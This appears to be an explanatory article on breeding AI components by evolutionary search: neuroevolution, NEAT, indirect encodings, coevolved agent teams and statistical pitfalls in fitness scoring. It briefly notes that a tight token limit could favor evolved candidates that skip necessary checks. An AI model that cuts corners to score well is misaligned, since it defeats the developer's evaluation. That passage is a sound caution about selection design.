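# Breeding AI components: evolutionary search and recombination for networks, modules and subagents

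## What it means to breed an AI component

Evolutionary search is a family of optimization methods that keep a set of candidate designs, score each one, and make new candidates by changing and combining those that scored best. Its vocabulary, and loosely its logic, come from biological evolution. In artificial intelligence, it can produce the connection weights of a neural network, the wiring of that network, a blend of several trained models, or the instructions and code that turn a language model into a working agent. "Breeding" is a fair word for this because a person sets the test and so indirectly decides which candidates reproduce.

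### Components and subagents

A component is a part of an AI system that a developer can score and swap for another. Many components today are built on a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers specialize such a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples from a narrower task. They can keep the base model's weights frozen and train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes the leading kind of adapter, which replaces each weight matrix W with W + γBA, where A and B together hold far fewer numbers than W and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Only A and B change in training, so one server can keep many adapters in memory beside a single copy of the base model.

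An agent program, also called a scaffold or harness, is the code and prompts around a language model that make it act as an agent. *RocketSmith* (2026), which applies such agents to the 3D printing of high-powered rockets, describes the usual cycle. The program passes the user's instructions to the model, carries out any tool calls the model requests, appends the results to the conversation, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, divides the agent program into components: tools, context and memory, planning, and subagents.

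A subagent takes a subtask from a larger system, acts on it and returns a result. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working example. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off the lead agent's working text once it passes 200,000 tokens. It creates subagents that search the web in parallel, each with its own working text, and report their findings back. The lead agent then decides whether to create more subagents. When it has enough findings, a separate citation agent attaches sources to the claims in the report.

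The lead agent needs to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. In early versions, it gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and in one case a subagent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. With these problems addressed, the multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research evaluation, but multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats.

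Subagents are easy to swap because they exchange little information with the rest of the system. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which uses agents to write mathematics in a form that a computer can check, a subagent has no access to the coordinating agent's conversation and works only from the instructions, notes, files and model it receives. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a system for personal assistants, the coordinating agent receives the subagent's result without the reasoning behind it and does not depend on how the subagent works internally. A developer can therefore replace one subagent with another and compare the results.

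The separation is incomplete, though. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably change how subagents behaved, so a subagent's score depends partly on the system around it. A component can also be as small as a paragraph of text and still have a large effect. In the same project, an agent tried out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote its description, and later agents that read the new description finished their tasks in 40 percent less time. The agent did this by repeatedly revising one text, without a population or selection.

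### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary methods differ in detail and share a loop of five steps.

1. Create a population, the set of candidate designs that the search keeps at one time. Each candidate has an encoding, the form in which the search stores and varies it, such as a list of weights, a wiring diagram or program text. The first candidates may be random or may come from designs that already work.
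2. Score every candidate on the task. The score is the candidate's fitness.
3. Select. Selection is the rule that decides which candidates survive and become parents.
4. Vary the parents to get new candidates. Mutation changes one parent. Crossover, or recombination, combines two or more.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new population, until some candidate is good enough or the budget runs out. Each round is a generation.

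The introduction to the textbook *Neuroevolution* (Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loop with 100 random sets of weights for one neural network. The search tests all 100, keeps the best 20, and replaces the other 80 with offspring of those 20. Crossover makes a new set by picking weights at random from two or more survivors, in the hope of combining their strengths. Mutation then changes a weight at random, which can introduce values that none of the survivors had.

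Populations usually range from tens to thousands of candidates, according to *EvoFlock* (2026), which evolves the motion of simulated flocks, and a search may last for tens to hundreds of generations. A population of 100 over 200 generations requires up to 20,000 trials, which takes little computation for a tiny network in a simulator but a great deal for an agent that spends several minutes on each task.

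One generation is small enough to work through by hand. The four candidates below and their scores are invented. Each candidate is a subagent that looks up facts on the web. Its encoding is a list of four settings, and its fitness is the number of questions it answers correctly out of 20.

| Candidate | Searches allowed | First query | Second source required | Answer length | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
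| A | 3 | narrow | no | short | 9 |
| B | 10 | narrow | yes | long | 12 |
| C | 5 | broad | no | short | 14 |
| D | 3 | narrow | no | long | 7 |

The selection rule keeps the best two candidates, B and C, and discards A and D. In crossover, a coin toss for each setting decides which parent supplies it. If the tosses pick B, C, B, C, the child, E, may make 10 searches, starts with a broad query, must find a second source, and answers briefly. Mutation produces another child, F, by copying C and changing one setting at random. Here it raises the number of searches from 5 to 7, a value that no earlier candidate had.

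The search then scores the two new candidates. E, produced by crossover, gets 16, and F, produced by mutation, gets 13. The population is now B, C, E and F. Its average fitness has risen from 10.5 to 13.75, and its best from 14 to 16. F did slightly worse than its parent, C, which is common and does no harm because C is still in the population. The crossover was lucky. If all four coin flips had gone the other way, the child would have had 5 searches, a narrow first query, no second source and a long answer, which is the same as candidate D with two more searches.

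The 20 questions in this example are a validation set, which the search uses to select candidates. A test set is a separate group of examples that the developer uses only once, to judge the winner. The developer needs separate examples because E may have won partly through settings that happened to suit those 20 questions.

### How the loop differs from gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by a different route. The developer defines an error L, a number that falls as the network's outputs improve, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out the derivative of L with respect to every weight. Gradient descent then moves each weight w a small step against its derivative:

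w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. For a network with a million weights, each step uses a million separate derivatives, one for each weight. The price is that the error must respond smoothly to the weights, so that the derivatives exist and a computer can calculate them.

Evolution needs only a score for each candidate. *The Basics*, the second chapter of the *Neuroevolution* textbook, contrasts gradient descent, which needs a clearly defined error function, with evolution, which can use any way of evaluating "goodness". Evolution can therefore work on things that have no gradient but can still be varied and scored, such as whether two neurons are connected, the characters in a line of code, or the words in a prompt. It also works for developers who rent a model over the internet and usually can't see its weights or gradients.

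Reinforcement learning has features of both evolutionary search and gradient-based training. It trains a model by letting it act and making the actions that led to reward more likely. The reward can be a simple pass or fail, as in evolution, but the usual methods for language models still compute gradients inside the model to adjust its weights, so they cannot rewrite the code around it.

A bare score, however, carries very little information. In the invented example, E's score of 16 does not show which of its settings produced that result. Choosing two survivors out of four has six possible outcomes, so that generation passed on at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. By the same arithmetic, the textbook's search, which keeps 20 sets of weights out of 100, passes on at most 69 bits per generation, however many weights each set contains.

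Reinforcement learning also learns from scores, so work on it gives a sense of the gap. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a language model learning to predict text can gain up to 16 bits from each token early in training and about 3 bits by the end. A pass-or-fail task yields at most one bit for the whole attempt, and reaches that maximum only if the model succeeds half the time. Over a 10,000-token attempt, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. Thinking Machines arrives at a ratio of roughly 1,000 to one for attempts a few thousand tokens long.

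These are upper limits, and learners on either side may fall well short of them. The Oxford piece adds that graded scores can carry more than one bit, and that a bit about success at the task may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a discussion board comment. Reinforcement learning has worked on language models despite how little information it gets, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why. It may work partly because useful changes to an already capable model are small. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to 320,000 bits if every attempt gives one. Even their smallest adapter, with about 3 million weights, had ample room for that information, and training it worked as well as training the full model. This suggests starting evolution from something that already works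 and varying a small part of it.

The contrast is smaller when the candidates are lists of weights and the mutations are tiny. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) showed mathematically that, in the limit of small mutations, evolving a network's weights is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added, and that the noise averages out over many independent runs. In simulations, they found the same correspondence for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks. Blind variation with selection can therefore follow the slope of the error without calculating that slope. The result applies to weights and a loss function, and it has no obvious counterpart for program text, where the smallest possible edit may break the program.

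Gradient methods generally outperform evolution where a good gradient is available. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, the textbook's third chapter, compares methods for training a small network to recognize handwritten digits. Backpropagation reached 98.9 percent accuracy on the test set. A simple genetic algorithm with 101 candidates reached 82.4 percent after 300 rounds. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy (a method that samples random variations of the weights and moves toward those that score well), reached 98.1 percent. These are single runs on an easy problem, but they come from authors who favor evolution and who accept that gradient methods often do better on tasks of this kind.

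The textbook's case for evolution rests more on breadth of search. Gradient descent and reinforcement learning mostly improve one solution, and can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change improves the design even though much better ones exist elsewhere. A population can occupy several promising regions at once, and crossover can jump between them. That advantage lasts only while the candidates differ. According to the same book, most of the survivors in a simple genetic algorithm drift toward a single local optimum over time.

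### A short history

Ingo Rechenberg coined the term evolution strategy in his doctoral thesis, and John Holland introduced genetic algorithms in the 1970s. Neuroevolution, the use of such methods to design neural networks, emerged in the late 1980s in papers that included work by Montana and Davis and by Miller, Todd and Hedge. In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, which evolves a network's wiring together with its weights. Interest revived in 2017, when reinforcement learning researchers reported that evolution strategies could compete with their own methods and run easily across thousands of machines. Until then, mutation had mostly meant random change, which works tolerably on lists of numbers but badly on program code. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2023; discussed in the textbook's chapter *Synergies with Generative AI*), Lehman and colleagues trained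 a language model on changes programmers had made to real code, then had it propose the mutations. Others soon applied the idea to prompts. By 2026 the approach was called LLM-driven genetic programming. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines how a language model moves through the space of possible programs when it mutates them repeatedly without selection.

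## Choosing the part to evolve and how to encode it

A developer who wants to breed part of an AI system must first choose the part. The options differ in how many designs the search could visit, how much compute it takes to score each one, and whether a person can read the winning design. The developer then needs an encoding for that part, and a poor encoding can make most mutations and crossovers produce broken candidates.

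### The units compared

| Unit | Size of the search space | Cost of scoring one candidate | Can a person read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One number per connection: about 100 in a small classifier, billions in a language model | From milliseconds in a simulator to a full benchmark run | No |
| Wiring | Up to 2^(n²) wirings for n neurons | As for weights, plus any training the new wiring needs | Only in small networks |
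| Whole modules | m^k for k slots with m options each: 100,000 for 5 slots with 10 options | One run of the whole system | The choice of modules, but not their insides |
| Merge recipe (instructions for blending trained models) | From one number to a few hundred | Blending the weights and running a benchmark, with no training | The recipe, but not the merged model |
| Prompt | About 10^1000 texts of 200 tokens | Often thousands of model calls | Yes |
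| Agent program | No fixed limit | Often thousands of model calls, plus running the code | Yes, with more effort as the program grows |

The number of possible designs is a poor guide to difficulty. The figure of 10^1000 possible prompts assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that a language model would never propose. A network with 100 weights has a much simpler space, but random mutation isn't biased toward sensible changes.

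Scoring usually uses most of the budget when the evolved part is built on a language model. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) evolved the prompt of an agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulator. The agent made an average of 18 model calls per task, so one pass through the 134 test tasks took about 2,400 calls. Scoring 50 candidates on that many tasks would take about 120,000 calls.

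If the search produces something readable, such as a prompt, a developer can review what has changed before using it, which isn't possible with a list of evolved weights. Reading a prompt can reveal an instruction that should not be there, though it doesn't always explain why the wording works.

It often makes sense to start with the smallest unit whose change could plausibly fix the fault. If a research subagent keeps consulting poor sources, a new prompt may be enough. If the underlying model can't do the task with any prompt, the developer has to change its weights or use a different model.

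### Encodings that survive variation

Some encodings scale poorly. Stanley and Miikkulainen's *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, which introduced NEAT, discusses an early method that stored a network's wiring as a string of bits, one for each possible connection. Ten neurons need 100 bits, and a thousand neurons need a million. The developer also has to fix the maximum number of neurons in advance and start again if that number is too small.

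Program text is far more flexible, but a small error can stop it from running. *Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems* (Hu, Trager and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by encoding each team as a structured configuration that lists each agent's prompt, model and tools, and which agents pass their output to which. A fixed interpreter then runs the team. The paper's system, EvoMAS, produced teams that ran successfully on 98.9 percent of tasks in a reasoning benchmark and 96.8 percent in SWE-Bench-Lite, a set of real software faults to repair. The figures for MAS-GPT, a language model trained to write such teams directly as code, were 71.5 percent and 1.2 percent. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to encoding alone. Still, avoiding crashes helps the search, because a crash gives almost no information about whether the underlying design was good. The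 drawback of a configuration is that it can only express designs that fit its fields.

### Why crossover damages neural networks

Crossover has its own problem with neural networks. A network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons can illustrate it. Neuron A computes max(0, x) and neuron B computes max(0, −x), so A responds only to positive inputs and B only to negative ones. The network adds their outputs to get |x|, the absolute value of x.

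One parent lists its neurons in the order (A, B) and the other in the order (B, A). The order doesn't affect what a network computes, so both parents are correct for every input. If crossover takes the first neuron from the first parent and the second neuron from the second parent, the child is (A, A). It gives 6 instead of 3 for an input of 3, and 0 instead of 3 for an input of −3. The opposite choice gives (B, B), and both children are wrong for every input except zero.

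Researchers call this the competing conventions problem, or the permutation problem. A layer of n hidden neurons has n! equivalent orderings, or 2 for two neurons and more than 3.6 million for ten. Some early researchers gave up on crossover for networks and relied on mutation.

Froese and Spier (2008), in *Convergence and Crossover*, argued that the damage seldom occurs in practice. In a simple genetic algorithm, the descendants of a few fit candidates soon take over the population. They inherit the same neuron ordering, so crossover mixes close relatives whose neurons already line up. Experiments on diagnosing breast cancer and diabetes, with networks of 100 and 181 weights, supported this. Froese and Spier also cite Hancock (1992), who was surprised to find that removing the alternative orderings consistently made results worse.

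This defense of crossover relies on the population having lost much of the diversity that makes crossover attractive. Froese and Spier expect crossover to do more damage in large populations and in those that deliberately preserve different designs. Their argument also doesn't apply to parents that developers have trained separately, because those parents share no ancestry within the search.

One remedy for such parents is to match up their neurons before crossing them. In *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, Uriot and Izzo (2020) paired neurons whose activity correlated. Matching now works well on much larger networks, at least when an exact match exists. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) reports that both its new method and an older one, which compares the neurons' weights, returned every neuron to its original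 position in shuffled copies of three networks, including the image classifier ResNet18.

Separately trained networks are harder to blend, because a neuron in one may have no exact counterpart in the other. According to *Model Merging* (2026), a blend of two well-aligned networks can still have a high error, because their neurons differ in the typical size and spread of their outputs.

### NEAT: tracking where each connection came from

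Alignment is harder still when the parents have different wiring. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) records the history of each part so that it doesn't have to work out which parts correspond.

1. Every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs, random weights, and no hidden neurons.
2. The encoding is a list of genes, one per connection. Each gene records the two neurons it joins, the weight, whether the connection is switched on, and an innovation number.
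3. Mutation can alter weights, add a connection, or add a neuron in the middle of an existing connection. In the last case, NEAT switches off the old connection and adds two new ones. The connection into the new neuron gets a weight of 1 and the one out of it gets the old weight, so the network's behavior changes only slightly at first.
4. Each new gene gets the next innovation number from a single counter and passes it on unchanged to all its descendants. If the same structural change occurs twice in one generation, both copies get the same number.
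5. Crossover lines up the parents' genes by number. Where both parents have a gene, the child gets either version at random. Genes that only one parent has come from the fitter parent.
6. NEAT divides the population into species of similar networks, which compete mainly among themselves.

The innovation numbers solve the correspondence problem by recording each gene's origin. Two genes with the same number descend from the same original connection, or from identical changes made in the same generation, so it makes sense to swap them even if their weights now differ.

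Species protect new structure. A new neuron usually lowers a network's fitness until evolution has adjusted its weights, and in open competition the network would die out first. NEAT decides which networks belong together by computing a distance:

δ = c₁·E/N + c₂·D/N + c₃·W

E is the number of excess genes, which have innovation numbers beyond the highest number in the other network. D is the number of disjoint genes, which also lack a match but have innovation numbers within the other network's range. N is the number of genes in the larger network, and W is the average difference in weight between matching genes. The coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term counts. In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen used c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0.4, and treated two networks as compatible if their distance was at most 3.0.

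Take one network with genes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and another with genes 1 to 7, 9 and 10. Genes 1 to 5 match. Genes 6, 7 and 8 are disjoint, so D = 3. Genes 9 and 10 are excess, so E = 2. The larger network has nine genes, so N = 9. If the matching weights differ by 0.5 on average, then

δ = 2/9 + 3/9 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76

which puts the two networks in the same species. However, the method also allows N = 1 when both networks have fewer than 20 genes. The distance is then 2 + 3 + 0.2 = 5.2, and they belong to different species. This detail matters to anyone reusing the published settings. Dividing by the size of the larger network keeps the first two terms below 2 in total, so differences in wiring alone could never exceed a threshold of 3.0.

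NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, and gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of its members' divided scores. Suppose ten networks in one species each score 20, and two networks in another each score 15. The sums are 20 and 15, so the smaller species gets about five of the next generation's 12 places, although its members score lower.

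Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT by removing its parts one at a time. The task was to balance two poles on a moving cart, with the positions and velocities of the cart and poles as inputs. The averages below leave out runs that failed to find a solution within 1,000 generations.

| Version | Average number of networks tested | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
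| Random initial wiring | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random initial wiring, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| Fixed wiring with 10 hidden neurons | 30,239 | 80% |

Starting with small networks and growing them mattered most. Crossover cut the number of tests by about a third, but NEAT solved the task every time without it. The effect of species is harder to isolate, because the version without them also needed random initial wiring. That version took only slightly more tests than the one with both random wiring and species, but it failed five times as often.

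On a harder version of the task, without the velocities, NEAT needed 33,184 tests on average, while ESP, the best earlier method with fixed wiring, needed 169,466. Much of the difference came from ESP getting stuck and restarting about four times per solution. These were tiny networks, and in the easier task NEAT's solutions never had more than four hidden neurons.

### Indirect encodings

NEAT stores a gene for every connection, so its encoding grows with the network. An indirect encoding instead stores a rule for building the network. In Frédéric Gruau's Cellular Encoding, an early example, each candidate was a small program of cell divisions that grew a network from a single cell. Stanley and Miikkulainen avoided indirect encodings in NEAT because they can bias the search toward certain designs in ways that are hard to predict.

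Stanley (2007) later proposed the compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, which describes the finished pattern without simulating its growth. A CPPN is a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns a value for that point. Its neurons can use various mathematical functions, such as a bell-shaped function, which produces symmetry, or a sine wave, which produces repetition. Combining these functions gives more complex patterns. NEAT can evolve CPPNs with little adjustment. Researchers have also used the pictures that people have bred with CPPNs to study how evolution organizes a network internally.

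*A Hypercube-Based Encoding for Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci, 2009) describes HyperNEAT, which uses a CPPN to set the weights of a much larger network. The developer first gives every neuron in the large network a position in space. For each possible connection, the CPPN takes the positions of the two neurons and returns the weight.

Suppose the neurons lie along two parallel lines, and the CPPN has evolved to compute

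w = exp(−(x₁ − x₂)²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the neurons' positions along their lines. Neurons directly opposite each other get a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at a distance of 1 and to 0.02 at a distance of 2, so each neuron listens mainly to the ones nearest to it. With 1,000 neurons on each line, this one formula sets a million weights. A mutation that widens the bell curve changes them all in a coordinated way, which a million separate mutations would almost never do. The same formula also works for 2,000 neurons per line without further evolution.

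Stanley and colleagues used the method to evolve networks with more than eight million connections for visual tasks. The method makes the search smaller but doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the finished network. It also depends on the task having a useful geometry, such as the positions of pixels in an image, which let nearby pixels share a rule. The entries in a customer database have no natural positions. A pattern with many arbitrary exceptions also needs a CPPN nearly as complicated as the list of weights it replaces.

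Language models can also be encoded compactly. A merge recipe is an indirect encoding in which a few numbers determine billions of weights. An adapter is a less extreme example.

### Parts that work only in a team

Evolving the parts separately can also make a large search manageable. Five slots with ten options each allow 100,000 complete systems but contain only 50 parts. But a part may have no score of its own. For example, a planner is useless without something to carry out its plans.

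In *Cooperative Coevolution*, Potter and De Jong give each part its own population. To score a candidate, the search combines it with partners from the other populations and tests the complete system. Parents mate only within their own population, and each population adapts to the others as they change.

SANE and ESP applied related ideas to individual neurons. SANE keeps one population of neurons and another of blueprints that specify which neurons to combine into a network. ESP (Enforced SubPopulations) keeps a separate population for each position in the hidden layer, so neurons compete only with others that could fill the same role. This also makes competing conventions less of a problem, because neurons that correspond across networks are in the same population. On the easier pole-balancing task, SANE needed 12,600 tests and ESP 3,800.

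Scoring parts by their teams' performance makes it hard to tell how much credit each part deserves. Suppose there are two candidates for part A and two for part B, and the pairs score as follows.

| | With b1 | With b2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| a2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the search scores each candidate by its average over partners, it keeps a2 and discards a1, which loses the best pair, a1 with b1. With only a2 left as a partner, b1 and b2 both score 6, so selection no longer favors b1 over b2.

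If a share p of the partners are copies of b1, a1 averages 10p, which beats a2 only when p is above 0.6. So a part that needs a specific partner has trouble spreading until that partner is common.

One remedy is to score each candidate with the best partners found so far. In the example, b1 averages 8 over its two partners and b2 averages 3, so the search would choose b1 as the partner. With b1, a1 scores 10 and a2 scores 6, so the best pair survives. This can still fail if b2 leads at the start, because a1 would score 0 and be eliminated before b1 became the standard partner. Adding a few random partners and counting each candidate's best result reduces that risk, but every extra partner requires another test, and when scores are noisy the best result may just be the luckiest. The search can also save the best complete teams, so that a winning combination survives even if one of its parts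 later looks weak.

The choice of partners made a large difference in *Designing morphologies of soft medical devices using cooperative neuro coevolution* (2025). It compared four ways of choosing partners and averaged each candidate's score over its partners. Across ten runs, designs improved steadily only with the fittest partners. With the weakest partners, progress stalled after about 60 generations, and with a mix of the fittest and weakest, it stalled after about 90. Random partners produced no clear progress.

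Averaging over many partners is sometimes the right choice, though. If a developer expects to replace part B often, a2 is the safer component because it works with both versions. The partners used for scoring should resemble the ones the component will work with later.

With more than two parts, it also helps to ask what the team would have scored without a given member. If a team scores 10, but only 7 without one agent's contribution, that agent's credit is 3. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this idea to train teams of language models by reinforcement learning. A shared reward would give every agent the same signal, including one that contributed nothing or made the result worse. The method undervalues redundant agents. If two agents both find the right answer, removing either one doesn't change the score, so both get zero credit even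 though the team needs at least one of them.

Sometimes the boundaries between parts aren't obvious either. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the approach to all the weights of a language model, dividing them into random groups and repeatedly regrouping them. Weights that depend on each other are hard to improve separately, and regrouping gives them more chances to be in the same group. With ten equal groups, any two weights have a 10 percent chance of sharing a group in a given round, but a 65 percent chance of sharing one at least once in ten rounds.

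### Evolving a team of agents together

Subagents are well suited to joint evolution because each works on another's output. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) argues that agents trained alone or in one fixed arrangement are unprepared for tasks that require them to work together in different ways.

The simplest approach keeps the arrangement fixed and adjusts its members. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) first improves each agent's prompt and choice of model. At the end of the round, a language model reviews the whole team, writes each agent's final prompt and proposes which model each should use. It is instructed to base the model assignments on factors such as an agent's role and the difficulty of its task, and to ignore the scores from earlier trials. This step therefore relies more on the language model's judgment than on selection.

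EvoMAS searches more widely, and can change a team's prompts, models, tools and connections. Even ignoring the wording of the prompts, four distinct agents with three models to choose from allow 81 model assignments and 543 ways to connect the agents without loops, which makes 43,983 combinations. EvoMAS starts from human-designed teams. Mutation changes one type of component, such as the prompts or the connections. Crossover takes the arrangement from one parent and mixes the agents of both. A language model proposes these changes after reading a record of how the parents performed, and another judges the results.

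Hu and colleagues found that mutation produced most of the improvement early on, when it could fix a specific fault. Crossover became useful once the candidates had specialized in different kinds of task, but it failed when all the parents shared the same bias from their underlying model. On a smaller version of the reasoning benchmark, starting with three human-designed teams instead of an empty pool raised accuracy by 15.6 percentage points, to 49.1 percent.

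Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, EvoMAS fixed 79.1 percent of the software faults in SWE-Bench-Verified, compared with 72.2 percent for a single agent and 73.5 percent for a majority vote. The vote is the fairer comparison because EvoMAS also makes several attempts at each task before choosing one.

Dylan and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they counted every model call. They tested a team of agents made up of a planner, an executor that takes the actions, and a critic, all running on the same 7-billion-weight model. The search improved one agent's prompt at a time while holding the other two fixed, and it was given the same total number of calls as a search that evolved the executor alone. The team completed 76.9 percent of the household tasks and the single agent 75.4 percent, a difference of two tasks out of 134, but the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The evolved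 prompts for the planner and critic ended up empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision.

Part of the explanation may be that three copies of one small model could add little to each other's work. When Hu and colleagues let EvoMAS choose a different model for each role, accuracy on the reasoning benchmark rose to 58.7 percent, from a best of 52.8 percent with one model throughout. But the one-model team had already beaten a single agent using that model, which scored 37.8 percent, so mixing models can't be the full explanation. The studies also differ in their tasks, model sizes and methods of counting costs.

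Joint evolution can also narrow a group of agents too far. *EVOCHAMBER* (2026) draws a team of three from a larger pool for each task. Always choosing the three highest scorers would give them all the experience and leave the other agents unused. *EVOCHAMBER* therefore reserves one place for the best performer on that type of task and fills another partly by favoring agents that have seen little of it. In that choice, an agent that has handled n such tasks gets a weight of 1/(1 + n), so a newcomer gets ten times the weight of an agent that has handled nine.

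## Scoring candidates and choosing parents

Selection relies on measured scores, and a score from a limited set of tasks is partly luck. Comparing many candidates doesn't cancel out the luck, because selection favors the lucky ones.

### Building a fitness test

A fitness test consists of a set of tasks, the conditions under which candidates attempt them, and a rule that turns the results into a number. The tasks should resemble the component's future work and distinguish between candidates. A task that every candidate passes, or that every candidate fails, can't affect the ranking because it adds the same amount to every score. If a share p of the candidates pass a task, their results on it have a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when half of them pass. Replacing tasks that are far too easy or too hard therefore makes selection more efficient. The final test should still have the mix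 of difficulty that the component will face in use.

Candidates also adapt to conditions that the developer set for convenience. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) evolved language models under a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The evolved models seemed to give shorter answers than the comparison models, which helped them in a later evaluation with a limit of 1,024 tokens. But a tight limit could also favor candidates that skip necessary checks.

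*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance in scores into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Repeated runs on the same questions average out the prediction noise, but only more questions reduce the data noise. When two models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger, so repeated runs can help a lot.

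Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. If a developer treats two models' scores as unrelated, a gap must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### The best of 30 equal candidates

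Suppose a search has 30 candidates, and each would get exactly 50 percent of all possible questions right. The search scores each candidate on its own random set of 128 questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 128) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. The 30 scores form roughly a bell curve around 50 percent. The highest of 30 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.04 standard errors above the center. The winner's expected score is therefore about 59 percent, which is 9 points better than it really is.

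The same calculation gives the expected overstatement, in points, for other searches among equal candidates:

| Candidates | 32 questions each | 128 questions each | 512 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 18.1 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 5.5 |

Four times as many questions halve the overstatement. More candidates increase it, but slowly.

The answer changes if all 30 candidates share the same 128 questions. An easy set of questions then raises every score together, which doesn't help any one candidate to win. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates affects the choice. If ρ is the correlation between two candidates' results on the same question, the expected overstatement is

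2.04 × 4.4 × √(1 − ρ)

Two candidates with 50 percent accuracy that are both right or both wrong on 75 percent of the questions have a correlation of 0.5, and the winner looks 6.4 points too good. If they match on 90 percent of the questions, the correlation is 0.8 and the overestimate falls to 4.0 points. If their results are unrelated, using the same questions makes no difference and the overestimate stays at 9 points. Candidates in an evolutionary search are often close relatives, so sharing questions usually helps. It doesn't remove the error they have in common, so an unusually easy set of questions can still make the whole population look several points too good.

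Real candidates also differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each again has its own 128 questions. The share of the winner's lead that is real is then

3² / (3² + 4.4²) ≈ 0.32

The winner is expected to score 10.9 points above the average, but only 3.4 of those points are real. With 512 questions per candidate, the real lead rises to 4.9 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) connects this calculation to the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. A prompt that scored higher because it happened to get easy questions doesn't pass that advantage on, just as a cow doesn't pass on the extra milk it gives because of better pasture.

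Hu and Tang measured the effect in practice. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions over 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round. The search kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. A separate set of 600 questions gave a better estimate of true accuracy. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions for selection, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites were real improvements, so there were many chances for a worse rewrite to be selected by luck.

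### Validation, testing and scoring the winner again

The winner's validation score can guide the search, but it shouldn't be the reported result. For the 30 equal candidates, the winner's expected score on 128 fresh questions would be back at 50 percent. Rerunning the winner on the old questions isn't enough, because that removes the effect of lucky answers but keeps any questions that happened to favor it.

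A score on a fresh test set is unbiased but still noisy. With 128 questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about 9 points either way, and reducing it to 3 points takes nearly 1,100 questions. The developer also has to avoid using the test set to choose between finalists, because that turns it into another validation set. If two finalists are equally good and each is tested on 128 fresh questions, the higher score will be 2.5 points too high on average.

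The starting design also needs a fresh score, because the reported gain is the difference between its score and the latest design's. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as a search with 16 selection questions. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to detect a small improvement.

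A developer who plans to repeat the search on new data may want to know how well the whole procedure works. To estimate this, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, freeze a shortlist of candidates at the end of the search and take a separate pool of questions. They repeatedly split the pool in two, use one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets, and measure performance on the other. The average over many splits includes the effect of choosing the weights, and no choice is scored on the questions used to make it.

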